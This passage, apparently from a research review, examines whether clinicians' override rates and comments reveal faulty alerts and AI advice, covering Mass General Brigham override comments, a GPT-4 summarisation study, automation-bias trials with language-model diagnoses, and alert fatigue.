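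Rubins and colleagues sorted 100 override comments and 100 comments from the face ratings by content. Of the 200, 19% reported that the alert had fired inappropriately, and another 12% described a false alarm caused by information the software could not read, such as a verbal agreement. In 14%, the alert had reached the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a similar case, in which an alert for hospital admissions fired accidentally when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The largest category, at 22%, was ordinary clinical reasons for an exception, such as the patient going home that day. The percentages for faults are probably higher than they would be for override comments alone, because half the sample came from the face ratings, which clinicians knew were for feedback and used far less often.

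In the most dramatic of the study's four cases, a team had built an alert to warn anaesthesiologists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. Someone temporarily made the alert fire for every adult to make it easier to take a screenshot for a training document, and the change went live by mistake. Negative ratings arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, but by then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

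The face ratings caught this error. Override comments would have been slower because they reach the team only the next day. A simple count of how often the alert fired would presumably have caught it too.

An override comment uncovered a second fault with carvedilol. The alert warned anaesthesiologists if a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours. One user wrote that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team checked the chart, found two doses of carvedilol, and realised that the drug was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. If the alerts that disappeared were all wrong, nearly all of the earlier warnings were false.

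The sepsis case is harder to interpret. Clinicians constantly complained that eight new sepsis alerts fired for patients who did not have sepsis, and that they couldn't tell why. The team decided the main problem was a lack of explanation, and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. The alerts fired as often as before, and clinicians seemed to like them better. But Rubins and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence of improvement and do not report checking how many of the patients had sepsis, so clinicians may have become more willing to tolerate alerts that were still often wrong.

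In the last case, an alert asked doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" if someone had removed it from the record. A user at a small community hospital complained that the alert was unhelpful. The hospital was too small to assign primary teams, so the alert fired there for every patient, and it was switched off at that site. An override rate pooled across the whole network could easily have hidden this problem.

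Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations. They don't report how many faults the comments revealed or how many the comments missed, so we can't tell from the study how sensitive the method is. The team at Mass General Brigham spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another 30 minutes looking into them. Going by the study's dates, they read roughly 440 comments a day, which leaves about eight seconds to read each one.

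### Can a language model read the comments?

Smaller hospitals may not have anyone to read the comments. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could summarise them instead. They used 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt, with at most 500 per alert. GPT-4 and two physicians each summarised the reasons for overriding each alert. Five experts in decision support then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones GPT-4 had written.

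| | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Only the difference in completeness met the study's threshold of 0.01 for statistical significance. The abstract also reports a significant advantage in usefulness, but the p-value for usefulness was 0.011. The experts found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising the comments on all 195 Vanderbilt alerts with at least 20 comments would cost $8.17 at November 2023 prices.

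GPT-4 has the advantage that it doesn't get tired or bored. Many clinicians responded to an alert about preventing blood clots by writing that the patient was up and walking and so did not need the treatment. GPT-4 listed this reason. One physician left it out, and the other took "ambulatory" to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, although the alert fired only for inpatients.

However, "accuracy" in this study means only that a summary contains no points missing from the comments. Liu and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 could distinguish a broken alert from a sound one, so the accuracy score of 4.5 is not comparable to the AUCs from Partners. The completeness score of 3.4, which rates whether a summary missed any important topics, is only slightly better than neutral.

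A summary can be accurate and still hide the fault. GPT-4 sometimes used vague categories such as "specific medical circumstances", while a physician noted that one alert checked the time of a blood-clotting test incorrectly, which a programmer can fix. Summarizing "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" as "patient already receiving treatment" would have omitted the drug's name and therefore the explanation. GPT-4's original summaries included example comments under each heading, but Liu and colleagues removed them so that the experts could not tell which summaries came from the model. One expert said that examples would have helped.

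Someone still has to investigate the reasons given in even a clear summary. GPT-4 listed an existing prescription as one reason for overriding an alert that offers naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose. The rule may have been failing to find prescriptions in the record, or the patient may have got the drug somewhere else. Reading more comments would not show which explanation was right, but checking a few charts might. Newer models would probably write better summaries than GPT-4, but they would still need access to the charts and the rule's logic to do what the reviewers at Partners did.

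### What a reason adds to a rate

The digoxin alert shows why the reasons for overrides were much more useful than a count would have been. Suppose the 503 alerts a week that disappeared were all wrong and the remaining 474 were right. If clinicians overrode 98% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones, the override rate would have been about 94% before the repair and 90% after it. Neither figure would look unusual for a rule-based alert. If the fault had been there since launch, there would also have been no rate from before the fault to compare with. The comments were useful without a baseline, because one clinician could show that the rule was misfiring by citing one normal potassium result.

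Clinicians at Mass General Brigham left 6,028 face ratings on alerts, about two-thirds of them without a written comment. The team does not investigate ratings without comments, because a frown alone doesn't show whether the clinician objected to the alert's logic, its timing or the record software in general. An override without a stated reason doesn't show this either.

Still, neither Aaron and colleagues nor Rubins and colleagues compared the override rate with the comments as a way of finding faults, so a high rate might be a reasonable way to decide which comments to read first.

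Clinicians also can't comment on an alert that has wrongly stopped firing. When alerts do fire, whether clinicians leave useful comments depends largely on local habits. At two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

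## Do people override more often when the system is wrong?

Errors raise the override rate only if people override wrong recommendations (d) more often than right ones (f). To measure both rates, researchers need cases where they know which recommendations were wrong. Some of the best field evidence comes from a case outside medicine in which a software fault showed wrong risk scores to people making real decisions.

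### A faulty risk score at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report for investigation or screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate each child's chances of being removed from home and of being reported again. The software shows a single score from 1 to 20, the highest across both predictions and all the children in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still screen out a flagged report with a supervisor's approval.

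The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real entries. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker saw (the shown score) with the score the model should have produced (the assessed score). Most pairs were equal or close. A "wrong" score here is one that the fault changed, regardless of what later happened to the child.

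Workers screened in 66% of flagged reports, so they overrode about a third of the flags even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. When the flag was wrong, they screened in only 57%. That puts d at 43% and f at about 34%, a gap of roughly 9 points. (The 66% includes the wrong flags, so the true f is slightly lower.)

This estimate is uncertain. In a 2022 follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova ran regressions on 23,626 reports from before and after the launch. They found only 41 reports with a wrong flag. With so few, chance alone could move a rate of 57% by 15 percentage points in either direction.

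The follow-up also compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Workers seemed to screen in the flagged reports more often, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither difference met the study's threshold for statistical significance, but both may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Workers can override wrong flags more often than right ones and still be influenced by some of the wrong ones.

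The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The county gave no formal recommendation for scores in this range, so these are not quite override rates, but the 30-point difference is much larger than the gap for flags.

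Some of that difference probably reflects how serious the cases were. A false zero can only replace a real entry, so the fault affected families who already had a record. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in underestimated reports even more often than correctly scored reports with the same assessed score. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high for the underestimated reports. The workers may have been responding to danger that neither score fully captured.

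These call workers were not clinicians, and they were unusually well placed to catch this fault. They had heard the call, could open the records that the software had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

### Estimating d and f from accuracy

Most medical experiments report how often clinicians reached the right diagnosis, not how often they rejected the advice. If each case has one right answer, accuracy still gives some information about both rates. When the advice is right, a clinician who gets the case wrong must have rejected it, so f is 100% minus the accuracy. When the advice is wrong, a clinician who gets the case right must also have rejected it, so accuracy is a lower limit for d. The true d may be higher, because a clinician can reject wrong advice and then give a different wrong answer.

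*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment of this kind, run by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 20% of right suggestions (f) and at least 19.8% of wrong ones (d). If they rarely replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong grade, they rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and their override rate would have been almost useless for detecting errors.

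Very experienced readers did better. They were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. This implies that they overrode 17.7% of right suggestions and at least 45.5% of wrong ones, a gap of at least 28 points.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw six AI predictions, three of them systematically biased, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with the biased predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. These figures show that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate than no advice, but they can't be converted into override rates because participants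 judged the likelihood of three diagnoses for each patient.

### Trials with language-model advice

Trials of language models have produced a similar drop in accuracy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group without planted errors.

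The 76.1% is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with bad advice. If the physicians matched the other group when the advice was sound, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice, or about 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. That would put d above 50% and f around 10%. But NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Some of the correct answers may have come from physicians who never read the bad advice, so d could be lower among those who did.

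In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) directly measured agreement with the advice. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The wrong diagnoses in that output were GPT-4's own errors. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation overrode about 70–75% of the wrong diagnoses and 10–19% of the right ones. The rates varied with whether the accompanying text was also correct. This gap of more than 50 percentage points is close to that in the earlier worked example.

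In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and could change each answer after seeing the one from CORA, a language-model system that searches and cites medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

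That 64.6% leaves out physicians who were wrong from the start, so it isn't d. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so d was at least 34%. In another 44, they were wrong both before and after seeing CORA's answer, and we can't tell from the counts how many of them agreed with it. If none did, d could be as high as 82%. When CORA was right, physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 decisions, so f was about 10%.

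The table also includes a simulation from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 radiology residents assessed written breast-imaging cases. Each resident received a mix of sensible and deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. For this study, the table uses the accuracy of the residents' recommended next steps.

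| Group and type of advice | Override when wrong (d) | Override when right (f) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers, high-risk flag | 43% | about 34% | about 9 |
| Mammography, inexperienced readers | at least 20% | 20% | about 0 or more |
| Mammography, moderately experienced readers | at least 25% | 19% | at least 6 |
| Mammography, very experienced readers | at least 46% | 18% | at least 28 |
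| Breast vignettes, early-stage residents | at least 45% | 23% | at least 23 |
| Breast vignettes, advanced residents | at least 89% | 9% | at least 80 |
| Radiologists, single GPT-4 diagnosis | 69–75% | 10–19% | 51–65 |
| Radiologists, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% | 60–64 |
| Radiologists, GPT-4 list of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% | −5 to 24 |
| Dermatology physicians, CORA with citations | 34–82% | 10% | 23–71 |

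Most of these values are calculated from published accuracy figures or counts. The studies also used different tasks and kinds of error, so a difference between two rows may have little to do with the participants.

### Expertise

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and experienced clinicians mostly do better in them. In the breast-imaging simulation, wrong risk estimates lowered the accuracy of early-stage residents' recommendations from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In malignant cases, early-stage residents recommended the right next step 92% of the time when the AI estimate was sensible and 48% of the time when it was wrong.

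Atman and colleagues also asked the residents to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median fell from 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. However, each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so the advanced residents might also have missed subtler errors.

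*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when an AI tool marked aneurysms that were not there on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

Those very experienced readers showed no automation bias on this measure. They failed to dismiss the false finding completely in 11 of 30 readings with the AI, but they had some suspicion in just as many readings without it. So d can be well below 100% even when the software has no influence.

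Experience does not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice either. All but three of the dermatology physicians had finished their residency, and 20 had at least ten years of post-residency experience. The group still gave up about a third of its correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed.

In a hospital, the same software could therefore produce a different gap on each shift. If it made more errors, senior doctors might override it noticeably more often, while new residents might hardly change how often they do.

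### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot flaws in an AI's reasoning, which could raise d, by showing some participants which parts of an image had driven the prediction. The biased models sometimes relied on plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and the explanations highlighted them, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy with biased predictions was 63.9% with the explanations and 61.7% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

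Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and overrode 70% of its wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses overrode only 20–37% of the wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list can seem complete and so discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

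GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the plain format, four with step-by-step reasoning and seven in the list format (counting only the first diagnosis on the list). Each estimate of d therefore depends on only a few cases, which makes the comparison weaker than it might seem from the number of radiologists. Those cases also differed between formats, so some of the difference in d may be due to how easy the mistakes were to spot. The plain format also had a d of around 70%, so there is little sign that the reasoning itself made radiologists reject more errors.

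The most worrying result involved citations. When CORA was wrong and a physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer. If they had checked the sources and found convincing support in at least one, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so their study can't show that the citations changed people's minds. A physician who already doubted their own answer might have read the source more generously. Questions where a source appears to support the wrong answer may also be harder. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. An update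 that adds persuasive citations could therefore lower the override rate without improving the answers.

Warnings about particular answers may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on three language models' judgements. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown, and an overall score doesn't show whether physicians overrode more wrong recommendations or fewer correct ones.

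### Judging first, and judging in a hurry

In the dermatology study, physicians gave their own answer first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA wrongly contradicted. They also adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right, so answering first did not make them unwilling to change their minds. The study can't show how much answering first affected their decisions because it had no group that saw the advice immediately.

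*AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reports that physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This doesn't settle the main question for monitoring, because an order could improve accuracy by raising d, lowering f, or both. Fogliato and colleagues, reviewing research on other decision tools, describe the evidence for asking people to judge first as mixed.

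Some effects of advice would not show up as an override or an acceptance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms, then reassessed them with AI. Sometimes they kept the grade and changed only how confident they felt, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

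There is less evidence about time pressure. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' trial argued that the usual pressures of clinical work would worsen automation bias, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure can increase overreliance. But the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six vignettes, or more than 12 minutes each, and none of the trials described here deliberately varied the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. If so, a rushed clinician would probably override fewer of the errors that take a long search of the chart to find.

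### From vignettes to wards

Most of these experiments had far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate. In the two trials with ChatGPT, physicians who received planted errors saw them in half of their recommendations. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 got 20% to 35% of diagnoses wrong, depending on the format. People who keep seeing bad advice may start checking every recommendation, which would make d higher in the experiment than on a ward where one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

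Harm can also look negligible in studies where errors are rarer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI model, and only 12 (0.2%) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is reassuring about the tool as a whole, but the denominator includes all the readings where the model was right. The dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in only 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where this could have happened.

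Higher stakes could raise or lower d. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people may behave differently with hypothetical calls than with a real allegation of abuse. A doctor whose own patient might be harmed has more reason to check than a volunteer with a vignette. But a volunteer can disagree with the AI freely, while a doctor may have to type a justification or persuade a supervisor, and may worry about having to defend the override later. These burdens could lower both d and f, and how well the override rate signals failure would then depend on which falls more.

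Access to the patient should help clinicians catch certain errors. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had an average of 55 words of text and at least one image for each case, whereas a clinician on a ward can ask the patient about a drug or repeat a blood pressure reading. This helps if the software has missed something in the chart or something the patient can report, much as the hotline workers could check the records behind the score. It helps less with a risk score for a future event, because the clinician can't look up anything to prove that a 30% risk should have been 15%.

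Finally, the experiments encouraged people to pay attention. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to rate whether CORA's sources supported its answer before they made a final decision. Few busy clinicians would do that for every recommendation, so d may well be lower in ordinary use. The hotline study avoids this problem because the workers were doing their normal jobs and the researchers analysed their decisions afterwards. It also has the smallest clearly measured gap for an explicit recommendation, although the need for a supervisor's approval and the small number of wrong flags could explain much of the small gap.

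### How wide is the gap, and does it last?

These studies support a gap between d and f of about zero to 65 points. The advanced residents' 80 points came from ten people who saw conspicuously wrong estimates in written cases, so it would be unwise to plan around it. For people who read the advice and know the field, 10 to 60 points is a reasonable working assumption, but a hospital shouldn't assume its own gap is above zero without measuring it.

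If the gap between d and f is 10 to 60 points, doubling the error rate from 5% to 10% would raise the override rate by half a point to three points. An increase at the low end would be very hard to detect. If the hotline's d and f stayed at 43% and 34%, for example, the same doubling would raise the override rate for flags from 34.5% to 34.9%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the county would need about 176,000 flagged reports in each period to detect that change. Fogliato and colleagues had 10,946 reports of all kinds from the first 17 months.

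None of these studies followed the same clinicians long enough to show whether d declines as they get used to a tool. Spitzer and colleagues observed a single point in time and call for longer studies. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, much as a tool might by working well for months, but on a smaller scale. Because every reader saw those ten, we can't tell how much they contributed to the low d that followed.

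The hotline offers a little indirect evidence. When Fogliato and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the three months before and after the launch, the results were very similar to those for the whole period. The comparison shows no sign of a rapid decline in workers' ability to correct wrong scores, but it could easily have missed a gradual one. All the workers present at the launch had also judged calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, without that experience, would catch the same errors.

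The gap could also change because people see the software fail. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat the same mistake. If clinicians respond by rejecting everything, the gap may shrink while the override rate rises.

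## Why does the rate rise when the system has not failed?

The override rate can rise even if the advice is as accurate as ever. Clinicians may reject more of the correct recommendations because they have stopped reading the alerts, receive alerts that should go to someone else, have limited skill, or respond to payment incentives. The software may also start producing more of the alerts that clinicians have always overridden. The long-run evidence on this comes from rule-based alerts.

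### Eleven alerts and half of the overrides

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts from January to June 2023. The review excluded drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven fired at a steady rate, and clinicians overrode those eight 95.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the alerts outside the eleven.

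The review team asked a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff why each of the eight alerts existed and why people overrode it. The panel attributed three to design, one to overlapping workflows and four to regulation.

The alert that fired most often reminds doctors to check the list of drugs a new patient was taking at home. Doctors and pharmacists share that task, and the alert fires if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished. It fired 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. The reminder may be accurate each time, since nobody has verified the list yet, but the doctor can often leave that to the pharmacist.

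The four regulatory alerts cover nursing tasks such as discharge planning and nutrition screening. One prompts nurses to complete blood transfusion records that, according to the panel, they cannot complete during the encounter, so better logic would not improve that alert much.

An alert about suicidal thoughts is closer to a real fault. It responds to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list rather than to the reason for admission, and it suggests no action for the nurse to take.

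These explanations are informed opinions. The panel covered all the top alerts in one session, using each alert's name, count and trend without reviewing charts, so we don't know how many individual alerts were wrong for the patient.

### The alert that surged when masking ended

Override rates for the other three of the eleven alerts had risen sharply during the six months. The Mayo Clinic study includes a detailed analysis of one of these alerts, which warns when a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection.

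The alert was originally meant to give infection-control staff a list of patients to check. The hospital later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Overrides of the alert jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of all overrides.

The expert panel was not familiar with the alert, so the team set up two focus groups. The first, which was technical, examined what triggered the alert, how often it fired and who received it. The group found no logic errors and no changes to the software during the period.

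The second group, which included clinical staff from the affected site, found that the Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around the time of the jump and required masks only around high-risk patients, such as those with weak immune systems. Bedside nurses felt that monitoring isolation was the infection-control team's job. Many of the nurses were new because of high staff turnover, and the site had more complex patients and infection protocols than the other sites.

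The masking policy changed across the whole organisation, but one site produced most of the overrides, so the policy can't fully explain them. The interviews don't show how much each local factor contributed. The team recommended a silent alert sent only to infection-control staff. The study gives no override figures from after the redesign.

An override rate would have been a poor way to notice this surge. Clinicians overrode the three rising alerts 95.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the eight steady ones. If an alert goes from 1,000 firings a month to 2,000 and clinicians override 95% both times, the number of overrides doubles and the rate doesn't change. (The 95.3% is an average over three alerts and six months, so it could hide some change in the isolation alert's own rate, but a rate that high has little room to rise.)

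By contrast, a rate that pools all of a hospital's alerts can rise because an often-overridden alert fires more frequently. Suppose one alert has an override rate of 95%, and the others together fire 100,000 times a month with a rate of 75%. If the first alert goes from 5,000 firings a month to 20,000, the pooled rate rises from 76.0% to 78.3%, although clinicians respond to every alert just as they did before. That increase is almost as large as the 2.5-point rise from doubled errors in the earlier worked example.

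### Had the isolation alert failed?

The Mayo Clinic team calls the isolation alert a malfunction because it defines a malfunction as an undesired output of an alert within a clinical workflow. Reviewers at Partners HealthCare used a stricter test, which counted a rule as broken only if it fired contrary to its stated logic, and the isolation alert was working by that test.

The override equation depends instead on whether the recommendation was wrong for the patient. If the patients did lack the right precautions, the alerts were correct but went to the wrong people, and those overrides would count towards the override-when-right rate, f. But if the new policy had made some of the precautions unnecessary, some of the alerts were now wrong, and the error rate had risen although the software had not changed. The team does not report checking charts to see which was true.

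The alert had arguably failed as decision support even if its rule was sound. It interrupted people who did not think the problem was theirs to solve, and probably did little for patients who needed isolation. A hospital should still distinguish this failure from faulty logic, because the repairs are different. Engineers could spend weeks looking for a bug in the isolation rule when the main repair was to change who received the alert.

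### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers usually review charts to find out whether overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review by Poly and colleagues, covers 23 studies of drug alerts. The share of overrides that chart reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and varied even more for particular types of alert.

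In most of the studies, a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then applied the criteria to the patient's chart and settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement between reviewers was high, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, far above those in the Nairobi study.

Three of the studies show how much the results vary. Each cell gives the override rate, then the share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate.

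| Alert type | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% / 92% | 46% / 94% | 84% / 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% / 12% | 56% / 84% | 92% / 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% / 12% | 74% / 27% | 97% / 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% / 39% | 87% / 57% | 2% / 14% |
| Dose | – | – | 97% / 44% |

In the most recent study, clinicians overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, but reviewers considered 88% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with only 44% of the dose overrides.

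Together, the override rate and the share of overrides judged appropriate give a much better estimate of the error rate than either does alone. If an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong for the patient, multiplying the two gives the share of all alerts that were both wrong and overridden. For the kidney alerts, this is about 85%. Clinicians accepted only 3% of those alerts, so the error rate could not be above 88% even if every accepted alert was also wrong. For the dose alerts, the same calculation puts the error rate between 42% and 46%. The calculation assumes that the overrides the reviewers read were typical, but it shows that reviewing overrides can be enough to estimate the error rate closely when clinicians override nearly every alert. At lower override rates, reviewers would need to check accepted alerts too.

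### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the variation is real, because hospitals use different alerts, and even alerts with similar names can differ. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* summarises another intensive-care study, which examined warnings about exceeding a drug's maximum dose. Reviewers judged almost 90% of those overrides appropriate, about twice the share for the dose alerts in the table.

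Results also depend on the criteria for judging overrides. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert, and reviewers can accept it at face value or look for evidence that the doctor monitored the patient. Poly and colleagues point out that there was no confirmation that physicians had done so. Two research teams could treat this reason differently and report very different results, even if the reviewers within each team agreed almost perfectly.

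Sampling can also affect the estimates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 drug-interaction overrides in primary care were appropriate, but it sampled only the 62 providers who overrode most often, taking eight overrides from each. The 29.4% at the bottom of the review's range comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined 289 overrides by only 35 prescribers.

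Newer research has not narrowed the range. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

Most studies also don't distinguish between whether an alert fired according to its rule and whether the doctor was right to override it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* judged the two separately at two Saudi hospitals. Of 307 overridden alerts, 246 had fired correctly and 244 were appropriate to override. At least 183 of them, or 60%, must therefore have been both, which means that neither the rule nor the doctor had gone wrong in the usual sense.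 The clearest example is the egg-allergy alert, which mostly fired for children's vaccines and for emulsions in intravenous nutrition. All 40 sampled egg-allergy alerts had followed the rule, and doctors were right to override 38 of them.

The sample included roughly equal numbers of alerts from most types, so the 60% does not describe the hospitals' alerts as a whole. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts but only 12% of the sample.

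### Harm after inappropriate overrides

High override rates can be harmful even when many of the overrides are sound. Poly and colleagues report that in the 2016–2017 intensive-care study, possible or definite adverse drug events (injuries from a medication) followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for patient differences, the odds were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. For maximum-dose warnings, the event rates were 5.0 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

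The earlier intensive-care study found far fewer injuries, identifying seven adverse drug events across more than 47,000 overridden alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). These events were also more likely when clinicians had overridden the alert in error.

This doesn't prove that the overrides caused the injuries. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate if the patient was already at high risk from the drug, and these patients are more likely to be harmed regardless of the alert. For many of the injuries, the drug was also only a possible cause. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that a hospital should check which alerts clinicians are rejecting before dismissing a rising override rate.

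### More alerts and more repeats

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it among 112 primary care clinicians in New York. One was that clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters (overload). The other was that an alert loses its effect as people get used to it (desensitisation).

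They found more support for overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference, so being busy alone did not seem to be the problem.

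The 30% is a relative drop. If clinicians accept 20% of reminders, a 30% drop would lower acceptance to 14% and raise the override rate from 80% to 86%. That 6-point rise is more than double the 2.5-point rise from doubled errors, and it could happen even if every reminder were as accurate as before.

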